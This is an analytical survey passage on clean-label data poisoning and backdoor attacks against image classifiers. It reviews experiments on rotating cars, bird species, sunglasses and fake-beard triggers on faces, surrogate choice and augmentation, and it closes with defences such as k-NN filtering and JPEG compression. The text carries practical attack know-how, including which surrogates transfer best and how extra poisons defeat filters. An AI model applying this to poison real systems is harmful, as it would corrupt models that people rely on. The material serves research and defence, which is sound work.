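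The car photographs vary mostly in angle, so the team took their own pictures of a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard. They photographed each object from different sides in two scenes, with different backgrounds and lighting, and gave the attacker ten pictures from each scene. Their attack used the same ImageNet classes and settings as before and succeeded on 54.92% of the remaining pictures.

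This is close to the result for the cars, but the attacker had 20 known views instead of ten. The known views included both scenes, so the experiment measures success on new photographs taken in familiar places. A test with known views from one room and held-out views from another would be harder. The paper gives no rate for the cosine loss on these objects, so these results don't show whether the new loss works better when the light changes.

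Chen and colleagues also ran one trial for each kind of target on the full ImageNet, again with ResNet-18. The victim's network assigned 99.21% of the held-out views of a car and 100% of the held-out views of another target object to the poison class. The surrogate trained for 60 passes through the data and the victim's network for 120, so the attack did not depend on identical training schedules.

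These figures are far above the averages on the 100-class subset, but each comes from one object and one set of poisons, and some targets are much easier than others. The number of poisons is also unclear. The paper gives the same settings as for the subset, apart from fewer rounds of retraining, but poisoning 0.5% of the full ImageNet would take about five times as many images as an average class contains. The attacker must therefore have used fewer poisons or taken some from other classes.

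## One object, a category, or a physical trigger

The success rates on cars count only photographs of the target car, so they do not show how the victim model labels other cars. An attacker who wants one car mislabelled would normally want the others unaffected. An attack can also target a whole group of similar images, or anyone who wears a certain pair of glasses, rather than a single object.

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, give definitions that fit all of these aims. The attacker chooses a filter function $F$, which is 1 for images that the attack should affect and 0 for all others. Let $f_0$ be the model trained on clean data and $f_p$ the model trained with the poisons. Target damage is the rise in the error rate inside the filter,

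$$\Pr\big[f_p(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=1\big]-\Pr\big[f_0(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=1\big],$$

and collateral damage is the same difference for images with $F(x)=0$. The team measure both on test images that the attacker has not used. These definitions count any wrong label, but a version for a single poison class is easy to write down.

| Aim | Images that should get the poison class | Images that should keep their labels | What the attacker must control at test time |
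|---|---|---|---|
| One object | Every view of the target object | Every other object, including similar ones | Nothing, once the object is in front of the camera |
| A subpopulation | Every member of the group, including those the attacker has never seen | Everything outside the group | Nothing |
| A physical trigger | Photographs that show the trigger, or only those of one chosen person wearing it | The same people without the trigger, and people with similar accessories | The trigger has to be in the scene, and the chosen person may have to wear it |

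### Attacks on a category

Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close to each other by some measure of distance. *Fragile Giants* (2024), a later study of subpopulation attacks, describes the target as a distribution of inputs instead of a known list.

The original attack adds images with wrong labels, so it is not clean-label. The team divided CIFAR-10 into 100 clusters of images with similar features. To attack a cluster, they added as many mislabelled images from it as the victim's training set already had from that cluster. When the victim fine-tuned a large pretrained network, the error rate on new images rose by an average of 61.6 percentage points in the five worst-hit clusters, though the damage to a typical cluster was smaller. For those five attacks, the error rate outside the attacked cluster rose by 1.3 points.

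A rise of 1.3 points in the error rate on a test set of 10,000 images amounts to nearly 130 extra errors. An average cluster has only 100 test images, so these errors could include most of a neighbouring cluster, or they could be spread thinly over the whole test set. The average error rate would be the same in both cases.

The team argue that an attacker can keep collateral damage low only by choosing a group that is separable from the rest of the data. Otherwise the mislabelled region also includes images from outside the group. The groups people would name are not always the easiest for a network to separate. On a set of face photographs, the team attacked groups defined by race and age, as well as clusters that an algorithm had found in the network's features. With twice as many poisons as group members, the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 33.5 points of accuracy, compared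 with 19.2 for the five worst-hit groups defined by race and age.

Similarity among the targets also helped clean-label attacks. Jagielski and colleagues ran gradient matching against sets of 30 known CIFAR-10 images, using 500 poisons and an ε of 16. On average, the attack changed the model's labels for 7.2% of the images when they were picked at random from one class and 13.4% when they came from one cluster.

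Photographs of a single object can be seen as an especially tight group. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, had already attacked 30 photographs of one dog at once. Their method estimates how changing one training image would alter a model's predictions. Jagielski and colleagues report that a single poisoned image caused the model to misclassify 53% of the photographs. The attacker had all 30 when making the poison, so the result does not show whether the attack would work on a new picture of the dog.

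### Birds of one species

Chen and colleagues tried their clean-label attack on a subpopulation by replacing the target car with a species of bird. The attacker had 20 photographs of the species from CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird pictures sorted by species. The team tested the attack on the remaining photographs of that species and kept the other settings from their CIFAR-10 experiments. The success rates below are for the product loss, which matches both the direction and the length of the gradients.

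| Network | New views of a car, 10 known | New birds of one species, 20 known | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 76.48% | 50.70% | 25.78 |
| VGG11 | 84.44% | 61.72% | 22.72 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.13% | 71.24% | 18.89 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 81.87% | 65.26% | 16.61 |

The attack did worse on the birds on every network, by 21 points on average, although the attacker had twice as many photographs. The team point out that a species varies more in appearance than a single car does. The formula for averaged gradients shows why more photographs may not make up for this variation. In the earlier example, the gradients of any two car views had a cosine of 0.5, and the average over ten views had a cosine of 0.67 with the gradient of a new view. If the gradients of any two birds have a cosine of only 0.3 (also an invented value), the average over 20 birds has a cosine of 0.52 with the gradient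 of a new bird, and adding more birds could not raise it above 0.55.

However, the bird photographs show different individuals and also vary in place, light, pose and camera, while the car photographs come from one turn in one exhibition hall. Some of the 21 points may therefore reflect these varied conditions rather than differences between individual birds. Photographs of one bird in many places would separate the two effects.

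Chen and colleagues also don't report how often a clean model's mistakes on the birds would count as successes for the attacker. For the cars this rate was at most 1.11%. It could be higher for the birds, since a network trained on CIFAR-10 may make more mistakes on small, unfamiliar birds. This problem has less effect on the comparison between losses. The product loss averaged 62.23% on the birds and the cosine loss 39.83%, a gain of 22.40 points, slightly larger than on the cars.

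The poison budget also affected success more for the birds than for the cars, perhaps because a more varied group needs more poisons to cover it. But the difference could also partly reflect the success rates themselves, since a car attack that already succeeds on 90% of views has little room to improve, while an attack at 60% has many images close to changing label.

The birds were still far easier to attack than the clusters of Jagielski and colleagues. With the cosine loss and ResNet-18, Chen and colleagues succeeded on 59.94% of new birds, compared with 13.4% of known cluster images in the earlier test with the same budget and bound. Chen and colleagues retrained their surrogate during the attack, which probably explains part of the gap. The cluster images also came from CIFAR-10, so the victim's training set probably contained many similar images with correct labels, and perhaps fewer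 that resembled the bird pictures.

### Keys and triggers in front of a camera

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied attacks on face recognition in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. (This is Xinyun Chen, not the Chen of the car and bird experiments.) In their "input-instance-key" attack, the attacker picks one photograph of a face as the key and wants the model to identify it as another person. The team note that different cameras would record the face differently, so the attack should also work on variations of the key.

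The researchers tested variations much smaller than those between real photographs. They made five copies of the key image, changed each pixel value at random by up to 5 on the 0 to 255 scale, and added the copies to about 600,000 training images under the wrong name. In all ten repetitions, the model then gave the wrong name to the key and to 20 new noisy copies. The attack also worked every time when the key was one of 50 photographs that the team took themselves, but each photograph was a separate key. The experiment therefore shows that the attack tolerates pixel noise, but not that it works on a second photograph of the same face.

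To check specificity, the team made noisy copies of a different photograph, and the model never gave these copies the attacker's chosen name. The team does not say whose photograph it was. If it showed someone else, the result is good evidence that the attack does not affect other people, though perhaps only people who look different. If it showed the same person, the attack failed on a new view.

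The same team also used an object as the key, such as a pair of glasses that makes the model give any wearer the chosen name. This took about 50 poisoned examples instead of five. Both attacks use wrong labels, which a person checking the training set could notice. The glasses need not reveal the poisoning, because the attack also worked when the team blended sunglasses into the images so faintly that they were hard to see.

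*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses correctly labelled poisons. The team photographed ten volunteers with and without seven accessories, including sunglasses and a fake beard. The attacker wants the model to mistake one chosen volunteer for another person when the volunteer wears a particular accessory, the trigger. The poisons are slightly altered photographs of that other person without the accessory. The dataset has about 140 photographs of each volunteer with each accessory. The attacker used half of the photographs of the chosen volunteer with the trigger to prepare the attack, and the team tested it on the other half.

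The attack with sunglasses succeeded on 97.8% to 100% of new photographs for five pairs of people, using gradient matching with ε at 16 and a tenth of the poison class altered. A similar attack on cats photographed with a tennis ball succeeded on only 10.3% to 36.3%. The team suggest that sunglasses hide the eyes, which the model relies on to recognise a face, while the ball leaves the cat's features in view. Sunglasses could cause errors even without an attack. In one test, a clean model misclassified the wearer as the other person in 26.21% of photographs, probably because that person often wore glasses.

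The team conclude that the poisons carry features of the whole distribution of photographs in which the chosen person wears the trigger. When they amplified the perturbations, the outline of the accessory became visible. They also removed all photographs of the chosen wearer from the training set and relabelled the poisons with the wearer's name. A network trained on this set recognised the wearer in 75% of photographs, although it had only seen altered pictures of someone else under that name. It did not give the name to any of 200 unrelated faces. The perturbations in this experiment were twice the highest bound in the main tests, so the effect may be weaker in an ordinary attack.

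The attack can also favour one wearer because the perturbations contain traces of the person's face as well as of the accessory. The team photographed other people with the trigger and the chosen wearer with similar objects, and found that the attack did not fully separate these cases from the chosen wearer with the trigger. The table shows how often the model predicted the poison class in each case.

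| Trigger and loss | Chosen wearer, real trigger | Chosen wearer, similar object | Other people, real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake beard, original loss | 98.7% | 50.8% | 12.5% |
| Fake beard, added penalty | 98.7% | 49.7% | 3.9% |
| Sunglasses, original loss | 97.5% | 0.7% | 13.9% |
| Sunglasses, added penalty | 97.5% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

The penalty counts against the attacker when the model assigns the poison class to other people wearing the trigger. It reduced those errors by more than two thirds without lowering the success rate, so wide coverage and specificity did not conflict here. It did not reduce errors on similar objects, which it does not cover. The team chose three similar objects for each trigger by changing its size, colour or shape, or by taking something worn in the same place. They call the choice subjective, so the difference between the beard and the sunglasses may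 only reflect how closely the substitutes resembled each trigger.

### A second car, new paint and a car half hidden

An attack on one car should not affect a second car of the same model and colour, but the classifier can distinguish the two only by their pixels. If they produce the same distribution of photographs, the attack must succeed equally often on both. Real cars differ in their number plates, dents and dirt, but most of these differences disappear in an image 32 pixels wide. At that size, "one object" means every car that looks the same, which is a small subpopulation.

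A repainted target car is still the same object, but the success rate $S$ does not cover it because new paint is not acquisition variation. Neither car study tested such a change. Results from Dao and colleagues suggest that the attack could still work or could fail. When they tested similar objects, with changes of this kind, the attack worked about half of the time for the beard and almost never for the sunglasses.

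Photographs of a car half hidden behind a van belong in $\mathcal V$, because the car itself has not changed. The motor show pictures hardly test partial hiding, because the cars turned on open platforms. Some evidence comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues, who photographed five people wearing the glasses from five angles. Their attack could work even when little more than the side of the glasses was visible. But the poisons had wrong labels and included ordinary photographs of people wearing the glasses, and success varied widely between wearers.

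### Whether wider coverage affects other cars

To work on new views of the target car, an attack has to use features that photographs of that car share. Those features must also be rare in photographs of other cars, or the attack will affect them too. Averaging features over several views helps find the shared ones, but these aren't necessarily rare in other cars.

Let $\mu$ be the true mean of the target's features and $\sigma^2$ their total variance, and suppose another car has mean $\mu'$ and the same variance. If the attacker aims at the mean $\bar z$ of $N$ independent known views, the expected squared distance to a new view $z'$ of the other car is

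$$\mathbb E\|z'-\bar z\|^2=\|\mu'-\mu\|^2+\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac1N\Big).$$

For a new view of the target, the first term is zero and the other terms are the same. Increasing the number of known views from one to five therefore reduces the squared distance from the aim point to both cars by the same amount, $0.8\sigma^2$. The other car's squared distance remains larger by $\|\mu'-\mu\|^2$, which does not depend on $N$ and is close to zero for a car of the same model and colour. Distance alone does not determine the label, but the calculation shows that a higher success rate on the target could come with more errors on similar cars.

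Overall accuracy can rule out only large effects of this kind. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them cars. With the product loss and ResNet-18, Chen and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 92.15% to 91.99%, a net loss of 16 correct classifications. Even if all 16 were cars, they would be only 1.6% of the cars, so the attack probably did not spread to cars in general. But if ten test cars closely resembled the target and the model classified all ten as frogs, accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

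Neither car study reports how often the poisoned models gave the poison class to the other cars from the motor show. Aghakhani and colleagues write that their attack maintains good accuracy on images of non-targeted objects, but their multi-target results cover only unseen views of the target car. Chen and colleagues report the attack's success on the target and the overall accuracy. An experimenter could test this directly with existing photographs by showing each poisoned model the other 19 cars in the dataset and comparing its errors with those of a clean model. Repeating the test for one, five and ten known views would show whether the gain on the target comes with more errors on the cars most like it.

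## What the success rates depend on

The success rate of an attack on an object depends on which photographs the experimenter uses for testing and on how closely the victim model resembles the attacker's surrogate models. In the literature, "transferability" can mean success on new models or on new photographs of the target object. Zhu and colleagues use it for new models, while Aghakhani and colleagues use it for both.

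### New views and new models

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested separately how well two early attacks transfer to a new view of the target and to a new victim model. In their re-creations of the original experiments, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials and Convex Polytope in 88%. When they kept the victim model but mirrored the target photograph before testing, the rates fell to 7% and 40%. With the original photograph but a victim network of a different design, they fell to 4% and 16%.

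The team mirrored the photographs because they had no other pictures of the same CIFAR-10 objects. They regard the results as an upper bound on how well the attacks would work under real changes of view. However, they had trained these networks without mirrored images, so a mirrored car may have differed more from the training images than the same car photographed from a few degrees to the side. The attacks might therefore do better than 7% and 40% on some real views.

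An attack can transfer well to new networks but poorly to new views of the object, or the reverse. In the preliminary experiment of Chen and colleagues, poisons made from one view of a car worked on newly trained networks, but mostly for views near the known angle. With ten known views and ResNet-18 as the surrogate, their attack succeeded on 90.13% of held-out views when the victim was another ResNet-18, but on 17.18% when the victim was a VGG11.

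Some published rates combine transfer to new views with transfer to new networks. Aghakhani and colleagues report a 49.56% success rate for the rotating cars, averaged over eight victim networks. None of these networks had the same parameters as a surrogate, and every test photograph was a held-out view, so a miss could be due to the new view, the new network or both.

### What the attacker knows about the network

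An attacker may have an exact copy of the victim's feature extractor, know only its design, or not know even that. The attacker may also lack the images used to train it. In their main experiments, Aghakhani and colleagues trained the surrogates and the victims' extractors on the same 4,800 CIFAR-10 images per class. To test the effect of this overlap, they trained the victims' extractors on the first 2,400 images of each class. They trained the surrogates on either the next 2,400 or a set that shared half of its images with the victims' set.

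When the attacker's surrogate networks and the victim's network shared no training images, Bullseye Polytope succeeded only 20 to 25% of the time, compared with 42.50% after 800 optimisation steps in the main setting. The attacker still had 18 surrogates and a perturbation bound of about 25. Part of the drop may be because every network in this test was trained on half as many images as before. The targets were single photographs of frogs, so the test does not show how much the success rate would fall for an attack on several views of one object.

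The benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues gives the attacker less in other respects. Its set-up for frozen extractors differs from the original Bullseye Polytope experiment in several ways:

| | Original experiment | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 18 networks of six designs | One ResNet-18 |
| Perturbation bound | About 25 | 8 |
| Data behind the extractors | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| Victim's own training set | 500 images, 5 of them poisons | 2,500 images, 25 of them poisons |
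| Targets | 50 frogs, all to be labelled "ship" | 100 random choices of target and poison class |

Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials when the victim used the same ResNet-18 as the attacker, with identical parameters. When Aghakhani and colleagues later tested the same poisons on other networks, the attack succeeded in 10% of trials on a ResNet-18 with different parameters, and in 6 to 9% on ResNet-34, ResNet-50, VGG11 and MobileNetV2. Almost all of the drop therefore came from the change in parameters, and knowing the victim's architecture helped the attacker very little.

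Even these low rates may include some ordinary errors. Clean classifiers in the benchmark are about 75 to 80% accurate. If their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the classifiers would assign 2 or 3% of targets to the poison class without any attack.

The tighter bound accounts for only a small part of the difference between the two set-ups, since it lowered the attack's success rate by less than 10 percentage points when there were 18 surrogates. The choice of classes also had a modest effect on average. The version of the attack that averages over dropout succeeded 40.83% of the time over all 90 pairs of classes and 47.25% for frogs labelled as ships.

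The number of surrogates probably matters more. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated two of the attacks in their benchmark with surrogates of several designs. They did not do this for Bullseye Polytope, but the two attacks use similar features. These are the success rates with 100 poisons:

| Attack and surrogates | Known network | Unfamiliar networks |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, one surrogate | 59% | 5% |
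| Feature collision, several surrogates | 40% | 33% |
| Convex Polytope, one surrogate | 38% | 2.5% |
| Convex Polytope, several surrogates | 33% | 28% |

Using several surrogates made both attacks much more successful on unfamiliar networks and somewhat less successful on the known one. This is probably because poisons made with several surrogates can't rely on the details of a single network and have to use features that the networks share. Some of the gain may also come from designs that the surrogates and victims shared.

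The poisons make up 1% of the training set in both set-ups, but the number of poisons depends on the size of the set. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%. A comparison at 1% can therefore favour either attack, depending on the size of the training set.

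### Choosing a surrogate

When the victim trains from scratch, no attacker can have its final parameters, but the surrogate may still share the victim's design or differ from it. Chen and colleagues used the product loss and ten known views to make poisons for the rotating cars with four surrogate designs, then tested each set on victims of all four. LeViT has attention layers, while the other three designs are convolutional. The last column leaves out the victim whose design matches the surrogate's, although the team's own averages include it.

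| Surrogate | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim | LeViT victim | Average on other designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.13% | 40.78% | 17.18% | 10.10% | 22.69% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 60.68% | 81.87% | 30.60% | 15.70% | 35.66% |
| VGG11 | 80.17% | 74.42% | 84.44% | 61.09% | 71.89% |
| LeViT | 32.89% | 14.03% | 57.32% | 81.97% | 34.75% |

All these rates are for held-out views. VGG11 was by far the best surrogate. ResNet-18 was the worst, although it had the highest success rate when the surrogate and victim had the same architecture. Testing only matching networks would therefore have led an experimenter to pick the surrogate that transfers least well.

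Success also depends on which network is the surrogate, used to make the poisons, and which is the victim. Poisons made with VGG11 succeeded on 80.17% of views against a ResNet-18, but only 17.18% with the roles reversed. The difference between the two designs is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the gap by itself. Chen and colleagues point out that VGG11 has no residual modules, shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer. But VGG11 is the only one of the four networks without them, and it also differs from the rest in other ways. The team's small ConvNet has no residual modules either, so using it as a surrogate would be a simple test of whether their absence explains the gap.

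The benchmark for training from scratch also uses ResNet-18 as the surrogate, with one target photograph per attack. There, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11, the same order as in the car experiment. Rates based on ResNet-18 may therefore understate the threat from an attacker who uses a better surrogate.

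The 71.89% average for VGG11 is probably higher than the attack would achieve against a victim whose design the attacker doesn't know. Chen and colleagues chose VGG11 because it did best on these same victims. When they tried another design, a small Swin V2 transformer, the attack succeeded on 41.03% of views.

The choice of loss still mattered when the victim network's design differed from the surrogate's. With VGG11 as the surrogate, the cosine loss had an average success rate of 51.31% on the three other designs, about 20 points lower than the product loss. The squared distance alone reached 67.77%, so most of the product loss's advantage came with accounting for the length of the gradient.

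Adding surrogates of the same design raised the success rate on some networks but not others. On the single-photograph benchmark, Chen and colleagues compared one ResNet-18 surrogate with four that had started from different random parameters. With the product loss, the success rate rose from 52% to 61% on ResNet-18 and from 42% to 57% on MobileNet-V2, but stayed at about 20% on VGG11. Surrogates of one design may share peculiarities, which an attacker could avoid by using several designs.

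### Cropped and flipped training images

Two networks of the same design can also differ because their developers prepared the training images differently. Geiping and colleagues augment the poisons with random changes while making them, without knowing which changes the victim's training will apply. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker is wrong about whether the victim's training uses augmentation. In their tests, the victim and the surrogate were both ResNet-18, and the success rates are for held-out views of the cars.

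| Attacker augments | Victim augments | Cosine loss | Product loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 82.40% | 90.13% |
| Yes | No | 12.14% | 33.57% |
| No | Yes | 38.76% | 62.88% |
| No | No | 39.26% | 79.42% |

With the product loss, the success rate fell by 56.56 points when the attacker augmented images and the victim did not, more than the 49.35 points lost by using a ResNet-18 surrogate against a MobileNet-V2. An attacker who does not know whether the victim augments has the best worst-case result without augmentation, a success rate of at least 62.88%. But most developers augment their images, and against them an attacker gains 27 points by augmenting too.

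The cause of the drop is unclear because the attacker's augmentation setting may affect both the surrogate's training and how the attacker adjusts the poisons. A victim network trained only on unaltered photographs may learn different features from the surrogate, in which case the drop is another failure to transfer to a new model. Alternatively, the poisons may weaken when the victim trains on them without the augmentation they were made for. Augmenting only the surrogate's training images, or only the poisons, would help separate these explanations.

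### Easy and hard targets

Even when the attacker knows the victim model's design, training data and training procedure, success varies greatly between targets. In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to attack 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes. They tried all nine wrong classes for each photograph, for a total of 900 attacks, and trained eight victim models per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded on all eight models and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. Among the attacks that didn't always work, the average was about 49%.

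The team wanted to predict which targets are hard without running an attack. Their simplest measure, ergodic prediction accuracy, is the share of correct predictions for an image during training on clean data:

$$\mathrm{EPA}=\frac1{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\big].$$

Here $y_t$ is the target's true label, and $f_{m,n}$ is the model after $n$ passes through the training set in run $m$. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 runs of 40 passes, which gives 4,000 predictions per image. A variant for images without a known label uses the share of predictions that match the most frequent one.

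For planes, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 images with the highest scores and 93.83% on the 50 with the lowest. One car that the clean models almost always recognised was mislabelled as intended in 22.22% of trials, compared with 98.61% for one that they almost never recognised. Some of the success on low-scoring images may not be due to the poisons, because in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and poison class, a clean model already assigned the target to the poison class. The team removed these combinations before testing their finer measures.

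The model's confidence at the end of training is a poor substitute for this history. In attacks meant to make the model label planes as birds, the team compared high-scoring images with lower-scoring ones that the final model classified with at least 98% confidence. Average confidence was above 99.8% in both groups, but the attack succeeded 46.8% of the time on the high-scoring images and 90.5% on the lower-scoring ones.

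The attacker needed about fifty times as many poisons to do as well on hard targets as on easy ones. For the ten lowest-scoring CIFAR-10 images, which were the easy targets, the success rate was 70.0% with a poison budget of 0.1%. For the ten highest-scoring images, which were the hard targets, it was 63.8% with a budget of 1% and 72.5% with 5%.

Prediction accuracy says nothing about which wrong label is easiest to induce, so Xu and colleagues add two measures that depend on the poison class. The poisoning distance starts from a clean model with parameters $\theta_c$ and takes one step that makes the wrong label more likely for the target. It is the smallest step size that changes the label:

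$$\delta=\min\big\{\eta>0:\ f_{\theta_c-\eta g_t}(x_t)=y_p\big\},\qquad g_t=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_{\theta_c}(x_t),y_p\big).$$

This $\delta$ is a single number, not the pixel perturbation $\delta_i$ in the earlier formulas. It is strictly a step size rather than a distance, because the parameters move by $\delta$ times the length of the gradient.

The other measure is a lower bound on the poison budget, written $\tau$. Let $\theta_p$ be the parameters after that one step. The victim's training can settle at $\theta_p$ only if the gradients of all the training images cancel there. The clean images pull the parameters away from $\theta_p$, and the poisons have to balance that pull. Since each poison can contribute only a limited amount, there is a minimum share of poisons,

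$$\tau=\max\Big\{\frac{\langle\theta_p,\,g_c(\theta_p)\rangle}{C},\,0\Big\},$$

where $g_c(\theta_p)$ is the average gradient of the clean images and $C$ depends only on the number of classes. A budget above $\tau$ does not guarantee success. The original theorem is for linear models with two classes, and the team apply a more general form to deep networks.

To test both measures, the researchers compared the easiest and hardest poison class for each of the ten true classes. The harder class had the larger $\delta$ in eight of the ten cases and the larger $\tau$ in eight, so the measures are useful but not reliable for every target. Prediction accuracy has similar limits. Across 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, which suggests that it separates the extremes better than it ranks ordinary images. On TinyImageNet, the relationship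 was sometimes reversed. In one test, gradient matching succeeded 65.6% of the time on high-scoring images and 25.0% on low-scoring ones. The researchers suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for stable predictions.

Difficulty also varies between targets in much simpler models. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measure difficulty as the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier can fit them and give a test image the wrong label. For one handwritten 0, changing two labels among thousands was enough to allow the label "4". These numbers do not carry over to clean-label attacks, which change pixels instead of labels.

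A small sample of targets can be misleading when difficulty varies this much. Aghakhani and colleagues tested all class pairs, using five target images per pair and eight victim networks. The networks labeled frogs as "ship" in 35 of 40 cases, the highest count of all 90 pairs, and never labeled ships as "frog". But the same attack produced the label "ship" only 47.25% of the time over 50 frogs, including those five, because the five were much easier targets than most of the others.

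### One average for different threats

Xu and colleagues studied photographs of different objects, so we can only infer that views of a single object also differ in difficulty. This is plausible because a clean model may recognise a car less consistently from some angles than from others.

If views can differ in this way, an average success rate of 50% could describe very different threats. Every view might be mislabelled in half of the training runs, in which case choosing an angle before training would not help the attacker. Or the same half of the views might be mislabelled in every run, in which case an attacker who can choose which side of the car faces the camera could succeed every time.

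The difference also matters to a system that looks at several photographs. Suppose a system misses the target car only if it mislabels all five frames of a short video. Three invented patterns with the same 50% average give quite different results:

| Pattern | Chance that the system misses the car |
|---|---|
| Each view is mislabelled in half of the runs, independently of the other views | 1 in 32, or about 3% |
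| All views are mislabelled in half of the runs, and none in the other half | 50% |
| The same half of the views is mislabelled in every run | 100% if all five frames come from that half, otherwise 0% |

The first pattern is unlikely in its pure form, because neighbouring frames look alike and should often get the same label. Real attacks may combine all three patterns, and an average success rate cannot distinguish between them.

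A paper on such an attack should give the success rate for each view, along with the view's angle from the nearest known view. It should also give the lowest success rate over any continuous range of, say, 30 degrees. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success on the targets that are hardest to poison, and this lowest rate would serve the same purpose for a single object. An experimenter could also use clean models to compute Xu and colleagues' prediction accuracy measure for every view, to see whether the views that resist the attack are the ones clean models recognise most consistently.

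Results for separate objects and training runs are just as important. In the main car experiment of Chen and colleagues, each average covers roughly 7,200 predictions but only ten combinations of car and poison class. If the success rate varied between these combinations with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points (an invented figure), the standard error of the average would be about 9.5 points. Testing 40 combinations would halve that error, but testing more views of the same cars would barely reduce it.

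## Defences and what they cost

A developer who suspects poisoning can remove suspicious images before training, alter all the images, change the training procedure or check the finished model's outputs. Each defence relies on some property that poisons have and most clean images lack. Each also reduces the number of training images, lowers accuracy or requires extra computation. Most published tests use single-target poisons, so it is often unclear how well a defence would work against poisons made to target several views of an object.

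### Filtering by neighbours

When Bullseye Polytope targets a frog, the poisoned ship photographs have features close to those of frogs. Deep k-NN, a filter from 2020, uses this mismatch between features and label. It finds each training image's $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space and removes the image if its label is not the most common one among them.

Bullseye Polytope's developers tested the filter on single-target poisons in a fine-tuning set of 500 images, with frozen extractors.

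| $k$ | Success with 5 poisons | Images removed | Success with 10 poisons | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.50% | 0 | 57.75% | 0 |
| 1 | 20.50% | 36 | 49.25% | 39 |
| 4 | 14.75% | 26 | 46.75% | 27 |
| 10 | 0.00% | 26 | 26.50% | 28 |
| 18 | 0.00% | 26 | 3.00% | 31 |
| 22 | 0.00% | 27 | 0.25% | 31 |

With five poisons and $k=10$, the attack never succeeded. The filter removed 26 images, of which about 21 were clean, so the victim lost about 4% of the clean images.

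More poisons weaken the filter because they share a label and lie in the same region of feature space. With ten poisons, each can have the other nine among its neighbours, so clean frogs outnumber them only when $k$ reaches about 20. A larger $k$ helps only if the training set has more images of the target's true class than poisons. When it had fewer such images than poisons, most poisons passed the filter.

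A target that belongs to no training class causes a similar problem. The developers attacked ten photographs of flowers, which CIFAR-10 does not include, so the poisons had no cluster of correctly labelled flowers around them. Setting $k=50$ fully stopped attacks on CIFAR-10 images, but the flower attacks still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping them required a $k$ above 150, which removed more than 70 of the 500 images, including 45 clean ones.

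A simpler filter computes the mean features of each class, called the centroid, and removes a fixed share of the class's images, starting with those farthest from the centroid. With five poisons, removing 10% of each class lowered the attack's success rate to 0.25%. With ten poisons, the filter had to remove 20% for a similar effect. With 25, removing 40% lowered the success rate only from 75% to 70%.

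Suppose the clean ships all have the same features, the poisons lie a distance $D$ away, and poisons make up a share $q$ of the ship class. The centroid is then $qD$ from the clean ships and $(1-q)D$ from the poisons. With five poisons in a class of 50, these distances are $0.1D$ and $0.9D$. With 25 poisons, both distances are $0.5D$, and the filter can no longer separate the two groups.

### Filtering poisons aimed at a mean

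Neither Bullseye Polytope's developers nor Chen and colleagues tested these two filters on multi-target poisons. Some of the likely effect follows from geometry. Let $a$ be the point at which the attacker aims, $c$ the features of a clean car and $f$ those of a clean frog, with "frog" as the poison class. A neighbour filter depends on which of the two is closer to $a$, and

$$\|a-c\|^2-\|a-f\|^2=-2\,a\cdot(c-f)+\|c\|^2-\|f\|^2 .$$

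The right-hand side is linear in $a$ apart from a constant, so its value at the mean of several views is the average of its values at those views. Deep k-NN should therefore find poisons aimed at the mean about as easily as poisons aimed at a typical view, and more easily than poisons aimed at an unusual view that lies close to the frogs.

The centroid filter might do slightly worse, because aiming at the mean of the views brings the poisons somewhat closer to the centre of their labelled class than aiming at a single view would on average. The squared distance from the frogs' centroid to the mean of the views equals the average squared distance to the individual views minus the views' spread. Both calculations treat the poisons as if they all sat at the aim point, but the attack fixes only their average.

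The number of poisons probably matters more than the aim point. An attacker who adds photographs but keeps five poisons succeeds more often on new views, but doesn't get the protection that extra poisons give one another. Running both filters on poisons made from one, five and ten views would show whether the aim point matters on its own.

### Altering the training images

Poisoning changes an image's pixels only slightly, so coarse processing may erase the changes while leaving the picture recognisable. Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of processing on multi-target poisons made with ten known views of a car. They measured success rates on held-out views with ResNet-18.

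| Processing | Success rate | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.13% | 91.99% |
| Gaussian blur | 90.02% | 91.92% |
| Reduced bit depth | 2.48% | 89.28% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 0.07% | 83.60% |

JPEG compression discards fine detail. At a quality setting of 10, on the usual scale of 1 to 100, it stopped the attack but added more than 800 errors on the 10,000 test images. Reducing the bit depth stopped the attack nearly as well and lowered accuracy by 2.71 points.

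The team reduced each colour channel to two bits, which allows only four values. If these are evenly spaced, they are 85 apart on the 0 to 255 scale. The attacker could change a value by at most 16, so most altered values round to the same level as the originals. If the original values are spread evenly, a change of 16 alters the rounded value less than a fifth of the time.

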